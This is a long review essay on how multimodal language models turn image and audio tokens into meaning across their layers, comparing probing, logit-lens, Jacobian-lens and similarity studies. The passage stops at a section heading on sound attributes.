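# Where Images and Sounds Take On Meaning Inside Multimodal Language Models: Layer-by-Layer Evidence and the Limits of Layer Ablation

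## How images and sounds enter a language model, and what it means to locate meaning in a layer

A multimodal large language model accepts images, sound or both along with text, and answers in words. People use these models to ask questions about photographs, describe videos and transcribe speech. Most open models are fused, meaning that a single stack of layers, first trained on text alone, processes the image or audio features together with the words of the question. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model that many studies use because of its simple design, has 32 layers.

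Researchers want to know which layers in that stack turn numbers derived from pixels into the answer "a dog". If the later layers no longer use the image, an engineer can delete it partway through and save computation. If only some layers process images, it may be enough to train those. Published answers disagree. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier studies that place the meeting of visual and textual concepts in the early layers, in a shared middle region, or in the late layers. Some of this disagreement comes from differences between models, but much of it probably comes from using "where" for several different claims.

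### From a photograph and a sound clip to a row of tokens

The standard design has three parts. An encoder turns the raw image or sound into a list of vectors, a connector converts those vectors to the format of the language model's word vectors, and the language model does the rest. *A Survey of Token Compression for Efficient Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) writes the same template for images and for audio, with only the input changed. (A few models do without the encoder.)

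*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes LLaVA-1.5, which joins an existing language model, Vicuna, to an existing image encoder, CLIP, that had learned to match images with captions. Software pads each image to a square and resizes it to 336 × 336 pixels. The encoder divides it into a 24 × 24 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide, and returns one vector per patch, or 576 vectors. A two-layer network called the connector then converts each one into a vector of 4,096 numbers, the same length as the language model's vector for a word. These new vectors, called image tokens, correspond to no entry in the vocabulary, and nothing in the design forces them to resemble word vectors.

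The number of image tokens varies by model. InternVL3.5 takes a 448 × 448 image and merges each block of four neighbouring vectors into one, which leaves 256 image tokens, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). Qwen3-VL merges blocks of four too. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), it also takes features from three levels of the encoder and adds them to the image tokens at the first three layers of the language model. The image therefore enters at several depths, and a rise in visual information over those layers may simply reflect these additions.

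The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a pipeline that would turn eight seconds of barking into 100 tokens. Software first resamples the recording to 16,000 values per second and computes a spectrogram, which shows how loud each of 128 frequency bands is over time. Each column of the spectrogram covers 25 milliseconds, and a new column starts every 10 milliseconds, so the clip yields about 800 columns. The audio encoder then shortens the time axis eightfold, so each token stands for about 80 milliseconds. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes the next version of the model, which halves the rate to one token per 160 milliseconds, so the same clip would take 50 tokens.

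Encoders have their own layers, which already mix information across the image or a stretch of sound. The token for a patch showing a dog's ear may therefore contain a lot of information about the whole dog before it reaches the language model. A study that starts counting at the language model's first layer leaves out this earlier processing.

Finally, the software puts all the tokens into a single sequence. *From Senses to Decisions* (Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order for a video with sound: system instructions, then video and audio tokens alternating in short time windows, then the question. The media tokens take up most of the sequence. For example, LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 tokens for an image, which is more than nine tenths of the combined total when the question is 40 tokens long.

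### What a layer does to a token

Every token position has a running vector, which each layer changes by addition. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the update for position i at layer l, leaving out normalisation, as

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

Here h(i, l−1) is the vector that arrives from the layer below, a(i, l) is the output of the layer's attention module, and f(i, l) is the output of its feed-forward module, a small network that works on one position at a time. Unrolled over a model with L layers, the final vector is the starting vector plus everything that every layer added:

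h(i, L) = h(i, 0) + [a(i, 1) + f(i, 1)] + … + [a(i, L) + f(i, L)]

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running sum the residual stream and compared it to a communication channel. Layers write into it, later layers read from it, and what one layer has written stays there unless another cancels it. Finding meaning at a layer therefore doesn't show that it arose there. If "dog" is present at layer 20, it may have been in the stream since layer 6, or since the encoder.

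Attention is the only module in a standard layer that moves information between positions, so if the question tokens end up with information about the dog, that information came through attention. Each position computes a query, which the module compares with a key from every position it can attend to. The comparison gives a set of weights, and the position receives the weighted sum of those positions' values, which are vectors holding the content to be passed on. Some recent models have other modules that also move information between positions. Qwen3.5-Omni, for example, includes Gated Delta Net modules, which pass information along the sequence through a running memory, so information can still move between positions when a researcher blocks only the ordinary attention weights.

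Attention in a language model is also causal, meaning that each position can attend to itself and to earlier positions but not to later ones. A mask enforces this by setting the comparison score for every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. Text generation needs this rule because the next word does not exist yet, but the rule also applies to images. Image tokens run row by row from the top left, as *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) points out, so the top-left patch cannot draw on any other part of the image, while the bottom-right patch can draw on all of it.

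The order of image and question matters more. When the image comes first, its tokens cannot attend to the question. *Seeing is Understanding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the image's representations therefore stay the same whatever the user asks. Any processing that depends on the question, such as picking out a dog's collar when the user asks its colour, has to happen at the question tokens or after them. The question tokens can attend to the image, and the last input token, from which the model predicts the first word of its answer, can attend to the whole input.

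In some models, image tokens can attend to the question. PaliGemma lets all input tokens attend to one another in both directions. Wang and colleagues changed the attention mask to allow this for image tokens, and reported an average gain of 6.2% over 12 benchmarks. In models like these, the image tokens may hold different content for different questions, so findings about them need to be checked in LLaVA before they are assumed to hold there.

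The standard layout also means that whatever the final layer adds to an image token cannot affect the answer. The model computes its answer from the last token alone, and attention in the final layer uses vectors from the layer before. This holds for any model with that layout, and no experiment is needed to establish it.

The main alternative to the fused design is cross-attention. In Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, Meta placed an extra layer after every fourth ordinary attention layer. In these extra layers, the text tokens attend directly to the encoder's output, which stays outside the stack. Multimodal training never changed the original language weights. Such a model has no image tokens in its sequence to follow from layer to layer, and visual information can enter only at depths fixed in advance. Still, when Palacios and colleagues activated only some of the extra layers, the middle ones had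 a larger advantage on benchmarks that relied more on the image.

### Four claims in one sentence

A paper that concludes that layer 15 carries the meaning of an image may mean that the meaning is decodable there, so a small classifier trained on that layer's activations can recover the label "dog". This doesn't show whether the model itself uses that information.

A stronger reading is that the model's own later layers can read the content in the form and place in which layer 15 leaves it. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares ideas of representation across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, centers on this difference. It argues that information in a convenient format may not count as a "representation" if no other part of the system receives it.

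The paper may instead mean that the content moves at layer 15, for instance from the image tokens to the question tokens. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) note in *How Vision Becomes Language* that analyses of attention weights show where information goes, but not what kind of information it is.

The last possibility is that the answer depends on computation done in layer 15, so the model fails without it. This is usually the claim engineers care about. But it can be true even if the layer does nothing visual, since a model can fail because it can no longer write grammatically or follow the answer format.

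*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria that the philosopher Harding proposed in 2023 for when activations represent a property: they carry information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and they can in principle misrepresent the property. The paper rejects the third criterion as a test, but it is useful for images. If a model mistakes a wolf for a dog, the content that explains its answer is "dog", and a classifier that recovers the true label "wolf" from the activations has found information the model did not use.

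The four can lie far apart, as in this example. A 32-layer model receives the dog photograph with the question "Which animal is this? A: cat, B: dog, C: horse, D: sheep", and answers "B". The layer numbers in the table are invented but possible under the design.

| Claim about "dog" | At the image tokens | At the last token |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier can decode it | 0–32 | 17–26 |
| Later layers can read it | 0–13 | 15–21 |
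| It moves between tokens | 8–14, out to the question | 15–18, in from the question |
| The answer depends on computation there | 4–12 | 15–32 |

At layer 15, a classifier trained on the image tokens easily detects the dog, but the information in those tokens no longer affects the answer because the question tokens had received the relevant information by layer 14. A classifier at the last token can't yet detect the dog, but removing the layer's work there would spoil the answer because the first traces of "dog" are arriving in a form that later layers can build on. Layer 15 could therefore be reported as carrying the meaning of the image or not, depending on the test and the token position.

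### Which content, and at which token

"Meaning" here refers to semantic content, which is what an image shows or a sound comes from, such as a barking dog. Low-level features, such as brown patches, edge direction, pitch and loudness, are a level below this. They often correlate with the semantic label, so a classifier can score well on "dog" by detecting lawn. The level above semantic content is the answer in the form the task requires, which is a letter in a multiple-choice test. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on some questions with an instruction to reply with only the option's letter, and many later studies measure only the probability of that letter.

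If "dog" were always option B in a multiple-choice experiment, a classifier for one would also be a classifier for the other, and a layer that encoded only the answer letter could be mistaken for one that encoded what the picture shows. Palacios and colleagues avoid this by reassigning the letters from question to question, so that "dog" is A in one and B in the next. Researchers can then tell whether activations reflect the animal or the answer by checking whether they group by animal or by letter.

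The table also shows why a layer number means little without a token position. *LatentLens* (2026) examines the image tokens and finds most of them interpretable at every layer. Palacios and colleagues examine the last token, which initially contains no information about the image and has to receive it through attention. One study could therefore report an early layer and the other a late one without contradiction. Wu and colleagues average over all image tokens, so a small dog that fills 20 of 576 patches contributes little to the result.

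Papers also number layers differently. Wu and colleagues call the input to the first layer "layer 0" and count up to 32, while Palacios and colleagues number the 32 layers from 0 to 31, so the same layer can have two numbers. Percentages help when models have different numbers of layers (layer 15 is 47% of the way up a 32-layer stack and 42% of the way up a 36-layer one), but comparing models this way assumes that depth scales evenly, which is open to dispute.

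Researchers have about half a dozen ways to collect evidence. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) separates tools that only observe a model from those that intervene in it. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from one layer's activations. The logit lens applies the model's output vocabulary matrix to an intermediate layer's activations to show which words score highest there. Attention knockout stops chosen positions from attending to others at chosen layers. Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another and checks whether the answer changes. Ablation removes or replaces part of the computation, for example by skipping layers or deleting the image tokens from some layer onward. Restricted training updates only selected layers and compares the result with a model whose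 layers have all been trained.

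## Classifiers and similarity measures applied layer by layer

To train probes, researchers run labelled inputs, such as photographs of ten kinds of animal, through the model without changing its weights, and save the activations at every layer. At each layer, they represent the photograph with one vector, which can be the last token's vector or the average over all the image tokens (mean pooling). They train a separate probe for each layer and test it on photographs it was not trained on.

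A probe is usually linear. For a vector h it computes a score for each label,

z = Wh + b

and picks the label with the highest score. Training adjusts only W and b. A more powerful classifier might work out "dog" for itself from edges and colours in the activations, while a linear one succeeds only if the activations already separate dogs from other animals in a simple way. The result is a curve of accuracy against depth, which has to be compared with chance (10% for ten equally common labels).

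If the curve rises at the last token, information about the label has reached that position or has become easier to separate there. A fall is harder to interpret, because the information may be gone or may have changed into a form that this classifier could not learn from the examples it had. For example, *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026) applies independent component analysis to image tokens to find directions along which activations vary independently, then measures the share of these directions that respond to particular objects. This share falls from the shallow to the middle layers, then rises again in Gemma and LLaVA but stays low in Qwen. The paper notes that a fall alone cannot establish that object information is lost, since the same information may be spread over more directions.

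### Early probes and the top of the stack

An early probing study, *Probing Multimodal Large Language Models for Global and Local Semantic Representations* (Tao, Huang and colleagues, 2024), gave four models an image, a caption and the question of whether the caption was right. To make each wrong caption hard to spot, the study drew 5,000 random captions and kept the one most similar to the true caption. A linear probe on the last token was most accurate at layer 9 of 24 in Kosmos-2, layer 18 in Qwen-VL, layer 20 in Emu and layer 23 in LaVIT. In all four models, accuracy declined towards the top layers.

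Tao and colleagues concluded that the upper layers lose information about the image as a whole because they mainly serve to predict the next word. To test this, they trained probes for 80 types of object, using a prompt that introduced a list of the objects in the image. In one version, the prompt named every object except the one being probed for, which made that object a likely next word. Probes in the upper layers then did better, while those in the lowest layers did worse. When the prompt named no objects, Kosmos-2 began its answer more than 96% of the time with "A", which carries almost no information about the image.

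The link to the next word is convincing, but the loss of information is less so. These models had not been fine-tuned for the caption task, and Tao and colleagues suggest that the words they were about to produce may often have been unhelpful. The decline may therefore reflect weak answers from 2023-era models more than a general property of upper layers.

### Changing the question under a fixed probe

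Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, used probes to infer what different layers do. They trained last-token probes to recognise dog breeds while the model answered one fixed question, whether the image showed an animal, with yes or no. They chose breeds because a probe for easier categories might be too robust to reveal small changes in the activations. Then they kept the probes as they were and changed the question in three ways:

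- New wording with the same meaning, such as "picture" for "image" or "feature" for "show".
- A new concept, "plane" for "animal", which turns the correct answer from yes to no.
- A new answer format, 1 or 0 in place of yes or no.

They kept only the images for which the model gave the expected answer to both versions. In LLaVA-1.5, new wording made little difference in layers 1–4. It did increasing damage after that, and at layer 13 the change from "show" to "feature" cut accuracy by about 40%. From about layer 14, accuracy recovered for the reworded questions but stayed low for the question about a plane. With the new answer format, accuracy rose over layers 12–15 and then fell. Yu and Lee inferred four stages:

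| Stage | LLaVA-1.5 (32 layers) | Qwen2-VL (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding | 1–4 | 1 |
| Combining image and wording | 5–11 | 2–10 |
| Reasoning about the answer | 12–15 | 10–20 |
| Formatting the answer | 16 onward | 21–28 |

These borders are approximate, and the paper elsewhere extends LLaVA-1.5's second stage to layer 13. LLaVA-Next uses about four times as many image tokens and a different base model, but its curves were much like LLaVA-1.5's, with its reasoning stage at layers 10–15.

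The measurements don't fully support the names given to the stages. A fixed probe fails whenever the activations move away from those it was trained on, even if a new probe could still recover the breed perfectly. The drop in layers 5–13 shows that the question's wording changes the last token's vector there in directions the breed probe uses, but it doesn't show that the model is combining that wording with the image. Layers 1–4 may be stable simply because few of the question's words have influenced the last token by then.

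Yu and Lee attribute the longer reasoning stage in Qwen2-VL to the architecture of its base model. The similarity of the two LLaVA models makes this more plausible, but Qwen2-VL also has its own image encoder and training data, and results from one model are not enough to separate these possible causes.

### Counting neighbours

Some measures need no trained classifier. Palacios and colleagues took the last token's vector for each image, found the 30 images with the closest vectors, and counted how many belonged to the same class. The average share is called label overlap:

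label overlap = (1 / nk) × Σᵢ (neighbours of image i that share its label)

Here n is the number of images and k is 30. If 27 of a dog photograph's 30 nearest neighbours are dogs, that photograph contributes 0.9. With ten equally common classes, random neighbours would give about 0.1.

The images came from ten classes in each of seven datasets, which covered everyday objects, dishes, flowers, scenes and textures. Each image had a ten-option question with shuffled answer letters. Average label overlap peaked at about 0.9, at layer 12 in LLaVA-1.5-7B (38% depth), layer 20 in OneVision-4B (56%) and layer 16 in InternVL2-8B (50%). In later layers, it fell below 0.4 as images with the same correct letter became neighbours.

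Because the letters were shuffled, the peak is good evidence that these middle layers organise the last token's vectors by what the picture shows. The fall is weaker evidence that the vectors lose information about the class, because distances depend most on the directions in which vectors differ most. Once differences between letters dominate, a linear probe might still recover the class from smaller differences.

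Palacios and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the correct answer on four question-answering benchmarks. Accuracy levelled off near the full model's own accuracy at about layer 14 in LLaVA, 16 in InternVL2 and 20 in OneVision. The logit lens, which looks for the answer in the model's output vocabulary, improved only later. A linear probe can therefore recover the answer before it becomes a likely next word. The probes could do this at or just after the layers where neighbours still shared a class, which complicates a simple sequence of content first and answer second.

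### Comparing an image with its caption

To find where images and text have similar representations, Palacios and colleagues gave each model a question with an image, and then the same question with a caption in place of the image. They compared the two sets of last-token vectors using information imbalance, which measures how well the nearest neighbours in one set predict those in the other:

Δ(image→text) = (2 / N²) × Σᵢ rᵢ

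N is the number of image–caption pairs. For each image i, the researchers find its nearest neighbour among the image vectors. They rank the other captions by their distance from caption i, and rᵢ is the rank of the neighbour's caption. If the image and caption vectors are unrelated, the average rank is N/2 and Δ is 1. If every nearest neighbour matches, every rank is 1 and Δ is 2/N, which is close to 0 for thousands of pairs. Swapping the roles of images and captions gives Δ(text→image).

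Here is an invented example with four pairs, whose vectors are reduced to positions on a line.

| Subject | Image position | Text position | Nearest by image (rank by text) | Nearest by text (rank by image) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0 | dog (1) | dog (1) |
| Dog | 1 | 1 | cat (1) | cat (1) |
| Wolf | 4 | 3 | car (3) | dog (2) |
| Car | 6 | 10 | wolf (1) | wolf (1) |

The wolf's image is closest to the car's, perhaps because both photographs show snow, while the car's caption is the furthest from the wolf's. The image-to-text ranks add up to 6, so Δ(image→text) is 2/16 × 6 = 0.75. The text-to-image ranks add up to 5, which gives 0.625. The text positions therefore predict image neighbours somewhat better than the reverse. (With only four pairs, a perfect match would score 0.5.)

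After training on images, the real models showed the least imbalance in their middle layers: around layers 16–22 in OneVision-4B, 8–13 in InternVL2-8B and 6–13 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Text tended to predict image neighbours better than images predicted text neighbours, most clearly in layers 17–27 of OneVision.

Both prompts in a pair contain the same question, so two inputs can be neighbours in both sets simply because their questions are alike. Before visual instruction tuning, each model showed a higher imbalance in the middle layers on the same questions, so the improvement must come from the training. Similarity between questions may still explain part of the absolute level of agreement.

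Another test in the appendix gives a different location. For LLaVA, Palacios and colleagues averaged the last 173 of the 576 image tokens and compared them with the average of the caption's tokens. The imbalance, averaged over both directions, was 0.44 between early layers, 0.33 between middle layers and 0.14 between late layers. Training barely changed the late value, which had been 0.13, but lowered the middle value by 30%. At the image tokens, then, the late layers match text best, but training changed the match more in the middle layers than in the late ones.

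### Probing the image tokens directly

The encoder has already processed the image tokens when they enter the language model, but the last token can only get image information through the model's layers. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) compares nearest neighbours among the tokens and finds coherent groups of image tokens at layer 0, while text tokens gain semantic information gradually. Its examples are patches whose neighbours come from visually related regions. These patches could share a colour or texture without sharing an object, so they are weaker evidence of semantic content than the label overlap results.

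*LatentLens* compares image tokens with the vectors that words have at different layers. In six models, image tokens at layer 0 most resembled word vectors from later layers, usually middle ones, though in Qwen2-VL the closest match was layer 4. By this measure, image tokens skip the early processing that words go through.

However, probes on image tokens can fail completely. Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida tested such probes in *Responses Fall Short of Understanding* (2026) with yes-or-no questions about documents, charts, words and simple shapes. They trained separate probes on the averaged image tokens, the averaged question tokens, the average of all tokens, and the last token. The models were Qwen2.5-VL-32B, Gemma3-27B and LLaVA-NeXT-13B. Most of the tasks had 100,000 training examples.

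For most models and tasks, the image-token probes stayed near chance (50%). Question tokens often did best in the early layers and then declined. The last token started low and usually reached the highest accuracy, often before the final layer. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the last token's accuracy jumped at around layers 12 and 43 of 64.

Kawasaki and colleagues suggest two reasons for the probe's failure. Averaging may have diluted small visual details, and the image comes before the question. The second reason is probably enough to explain the result. The label was the answer to a question such as "Is the background black?", and a probe that receives only the image tokens has no information about whether the user asked about black or white. It could therefore fail even if the image tokens recorded the background colour perfectly.

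### Dividing the information between image and question

Wu and colleagues tried to measure how much information about the answer each group of tokens holds. They used mutual information, which is the reduction in uncertainty about one thing from knowing another. Narrowing two equally likely answers to one is worth one bit. At each layer, they divided the total into four parts:

I(V, L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S

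V is the average of the image tokens, L is the average of the question tokens, and Y is the answer. R is information about Y available from either V or L, U_V is available only from V, and U_L only from L. S, called synergy, is available only from V and L together. For example, if the image tokens hold the colours of two dogs' collars and the question tokens identify the dog the user means, finding the answer requires both.

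Estimating these quantities from vectors of 4,096 numbers takes several approximations. Wu and colleagues averaged the tokens and compressed the averages with principal component analysis, keeping 95% of the variance. They trained an invertible network to give the values an approximately Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, then applied the formula for mutual information between Gaussian variables, I(A; B) = −½ log(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between A and B. They did this for LLaVA-1.5-7B on six types of question, using only examples the model had answered correctly, with at least 900 of each type.

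Vision-unique information peaked at layer 0 or 1 and then decayed. Language-unique information dipped around layer 13, rose sharply from about layer 19, and made up about 82% of the total at the last layer. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model translates visual evidence into a language form and then reasons with it. By the last layer, the question tokens have taken in visual information through attention, and this method counts that information as language, so the 82% does not mean that the model mostly ignores the picture.

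However, the paper's numbers are seriously inconsistent. The abstract reports synergy below 2%, but the results for the last layer range from 2.5% to 11%, depending on the type of question. The appendix defines R as the smaller of I(V; Y) and I(L; Y), and subtracts R from I(V; Y) to get U_V and from I(L; Y) to get U_L. Either U_V or U_L must therefore be zero, but the results list both as positive for five of the six question types.

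The totals are also implausibly high if Y is the answer to a question. They average 22 bits, enough to pick one answer out of four million. The paper defines Y in one place as a discrete answer and in another as the model's score for the correct answer, and it advises caution about absolute values.

The timing may be more reliable than the amounts. LLaVA-1.6-7B produced very similar curves, with an average correlation of 0.96 across layers. But it is closely related to LLaVA-1.5 and the researchers used the same estimator, so any errors in the method could appear in both sets of curves.

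### Words and voices in speech

In *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio separately for the words in a speech clip and the tone of voice, averaging the audio tokens at each of the 28 layers. They trained the voice probes to recognise the speaker's age group, gender and emotion. The accuracy of these probes was high in layers 0–6, dropped at layer 7 and eventually approached chance.

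The probes for words were trained on spoken commands to recognise the speaker's intent, such as turning on a light. The test commands used different wording from the training commands, so a probe could not succeed by memorising sentences. Accuracy was low in layers 0–6, jumped at layer 7 and declined from layer 15.

Yang and colleagues checked this with cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. They compared commands with almost the same words but opposite intents, such as activating and deactivating the bathroom lights. For each layer, they took the average similarity between commands with the same intent and subtracted the average similarity between commands with opposite intents. The difference jumped at layer 7 and stayed high until layer 14. This supports placing intent in layers 7–14 without relying on a trained classifier.

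The apparent loss of emotion is less certain. In *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge*, Chen, Ho and colleagues (2026) created speech in which tone and words often conflict, such as praise in an angry voice. They trained probes on about 65,000 clips to recognise five emotions from the voice and three kinds of sentiment from the words. In Kimi-Audio, emotion accuracy fell only from 76% at layer 1 to 68% at layer 28. Always guessing the most common emotion would score 25%. Sentiment accuracy rose from 81% at layer 1 to 88% at layer 14, and ended at 85%.

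Both teams averaged over tokens in the same model, so neither the model nor the use of the last token can explain their disagreement about emotion. The amount of training data might explain it. Yang and colleagues used 100 clips for each attribute, or 600 for six emotions, while each Kimi-Audio vector contains 3,584 numbers. A probe can easily fit so few examples without learning a rule that works on new ones. The recordings and the set of emotions also differed. Still, the larger study shows that emotion remains decodable in Kimi-Audio's late layers, though it becomes harder to recover.

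Chen and colleagues also compared averaged tokens with the last token. At layer 1 of Qwen2-Audio, emotion could be decoded with 73% accuracy from the average but only 25%, the same as guessing, from the last token. At layer 2, the last token reached 62%. A researcher who probed only the last token could conclude that emotion emerged at layer 2, although it could already be decoded from the audio encoder with 75% accuracy.

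### The same model at different depths

The table lists the main locations along with the choices behind them.

| Study | Model | Vector | Label or comparison | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | Kosmos-2 | Last token | Caption matches image | Peak at layer 9 (38%) |
| Yu and Lee | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Last token | Dog breed under changed questions | "Reasoning" at 12–15 (38–47%) |
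| Palacios and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Last token | Class of image, letters shuffled | Peak at 12 (38%) |
| Palacios and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Average of last 173 image tokens | Similarity to caption | Best match at 18–32 (56–100%) |
| Wu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Average of image tokens | Vision-unique information about answer | Peak at 0–1 (0–3%) |
| Wu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Average of question tokens | Language-unique information about answer | Sharp rise from about 19 (59%) |
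| Kawasaki and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Last token | Yes-or-no answer | Jumps near 12 and 43 (19% and 67%) |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio | Average of audio tokens | Intent | 7–14 (25–50%) |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio | Average of audio tokens | Age, gender, emotion | 0–6 (0–21%) |
| Chen and colleagues | Kimi-Audio | Average over tokens | Sentiment of words | Peak at 14 (50%) |

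The LLaVA-1.5-7B rows range from layer 0 to layer 32, a spread that differences between models cannot explain. Token position probably explains much of it, because image tokens have useful content from the start, while the last token acquires it in the middle layers. The two last-token studies of LLaVA agree fairly well, despite using different labels and methods.

The choice of label matters most in the later layers. Tracking the class of the image shows a peak followed by a fall, while tracking the answer may show a plateau or a late rise. Averaging over image tokens may also have hidden small objects, but none of the studies in the table tests this by probing individual patches with the same labels.

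Some differences do seem to come from the models. Label overlap peaks at 38% depth in LLaVA-1.5-7B and at 56% in OneVision-4B, although Palacios and colleagues used the same images, labels and token position for both. The later peak could be due to OneVision's different base model, its different encoder, or its training data, which included 85 million image–text pairs and 22 million instruction examples, compared with about 1.2 million examples in total for LLaVA.

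## Reading intermediate layers in the model's own vocabulary

A probe can only find labels that a researcher chose in advance. The logit lens needs no labels or training, because it reuses the part of the model that turns vectors into words. To produce a word, the model normalises the last token's final vector and multiplies it by an output matrix, W_U, which has one row for each entry in the vocabulary. Each entry gets a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. In 2020, a blogger writing as nostalgebraist proposed applying the same steps to vectors from earlier layers:

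lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

The vector h can come from any layer and any position, including image and audio tokens, where the model never outputs a word.

Qwen3-Omni's language model has 48 layers, vectors of 2,048 numbers and a vocabulary of 152,064 entries. Applying the formula to one audio token at one layer ranks every entry. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) did this at every layer for an audio token in a clip of a rolling skateboard. The Chinese word for "rolling" appeared first, followed in deeper layers by "skate" and "skateboard". The Chinese word for "skiing" then ranked high for several layers, but never first, before disappearing. Fan and colleagues compared ranks because probabilities and the scale of the scores drift with depth.

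The output matrix was trained to predict the next word, so the logit lens may show what would follow a token's content instead of the content itself. In *LatentLens*, one image contained the written word "couch". At the image token for that word, the logit lens ranked "es" and "potato" highly, as in "couches" and "couch potato".

### Why early layers look like noise

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the logit lens assumes a concept already lies along the direction it will have at the output. This is often untrue in early layers, because the remaining layers will still change the vector. The same paper cites earlier findings that the lens favours certain vocabulary entries, is unreliable in early layers, and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

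Image tokens can start out very far from words. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected a vision encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters, and trained only the small connector between them. They compared each incoming image token with every word vector in the model's input vocabulary. The best match had an average cosine similarity of 0.059, compared with 0.057 for random vectors of the same length.

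One attempted fix, the tuned lens, trains a separate linear correction for each layer, but it didn't make image tokens easier to interpret when *LatentLens* tested it.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced another fix, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models* (2026). It estimates how a small change to a layer's vector would change the final layer's vectors, both at the same position and at later ones. These effects form a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, which the researchers average over many texts and positions:

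J(l) = average of ∂h(L) / ∂h(l)

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J(l) h))

At the last layer no computation remains, so J leaves the vector unchanged and the formula becomes the logit lens.

For example, suppose vectors have only two numbers, and the rows of W_U are (1, 0) for "grass" and (0, 1) for "dog". An early image token has the vector (3, 1). Ignoring normalisation, the logit lens scores "grass" 3 and "dog" 1. But if the remaining layers usually swap the two numbers, J turns the vector into (1, 3), and "dog" gets the higher score. The early vector already contained the information about the dog, but in a form that W_U alone could not pick out.

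The correction is approximate because derivatives describe only small changes, and an average over many texts may not match what the layers do with a particular input. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that the Jacobian lens still works mainly with single vocabulary entries and works best within a certain range of layers.

Gurnee and colleagues used their lens to divide text models into early sensory layers, a workspace from about 35% to 80% depth, and late motor layers. In the workspace, concepts appear in a form the model can put into words and use for different tasks, while the motor layers prepare the output. The names come from global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness, but they describe functions and don't imply the models are conscious.

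### Image tokens through different lenses

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, applied the logit lens to the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5 and found that words for the image's content became easier to find in deeper layers. In a similar example from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), tokens covering a plate produce uninformative words in the early layers, and "plate", "white" and "round" appear only from the middle layers on. These results suggest that the language model gradually turns visual features into concepts.

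Newer work suggests that much of this gradual change comes from the logit lens itself. *LatentLens* compared three ways of finding words for image tokens in 15 models, and used GPT-5 to judge whether at least one of the five best matches fitted the patch or the rest of the image. On average across models and layers, the logit lens produced a fitting word for 24% of tokens. Comparing tokens with the model's input word vectors raised this to 32%, and comparing them with vectors of words in full sentences, taken from several layers, raised it to 68%.

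*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) also used input word vectors. In the shallow and middle layers of LLaVA-1.5, InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL, these vectors identified labelled objects more often than the logit lens did. About 40% of the image tokens carried no information specific to the image, so no method should be expected to find a fitting word for every token.

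Lee and colleagues tested the Jacobian lens on photographs of dogs on grass. With the logit lens, "dog" outscored "grass" on the dog's patches only from the middle of GLM-5.2's 78 layers. With the Jacobian lens, it did so by layer 12. A stricter test used six photographs of dogs and six of cats. It measured how often "dog" outscored "cat" on the dogs and subtracted how often it did so on the cats. By this measure, the Jacobian lens distinguished dogs from cats from the first layers on. The logit lens was unreliable until about layer 50, partly because it favoured "dog" even on cats.

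Lee and colleagues conclude that the encoder and connector deliver the concepts, and that the language model translates them into its own vocabulary. The test with dogs and cats supports this for GLM-5.2. But when they attached the same encoder to Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the Jacobian lens worked poorly in the early layers and the logit lens worked better in the late ones. So the Jacobian lens is not better for every model, and an early layer where it finds nothing may still contain the concept.

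Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, adapted the Jacobian lens to models that process images. They gave image, text and formatting tokens equal total weight, because image tokens are so numerous that they would dominate a simple average. They also subtracted the average vector for ordinary photographs, because otherwise words such as "photo" and "image" ranked highest for almost every picture.

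Qwen3-VL-8B received 128 photographs of 32 kinds of object, without a question. The object's name became easier to find towards the end of the vision encoder and stayed about as easy through the connector. It became harder to find at the start of the language model, then easier again in later layers. The meaning can't first appear in those later layers, because the name was already readable before the language model began.

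Results at the last token were different. Huang and Wang asked about three objects in each of 100 photographs, without naming the object in the question. They counted a photograph as a success at a given layer if the requested object's name ranked above the other two names for all three questions. The success rate was near zero in the early layers and rose sharply in the band of layers they estimated to be the workspace. The rise was much smaller when a grey image replaced the photograph, so clues in the questions cannot explain most of the rise.

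### Scoring a sound's attributes at the last token

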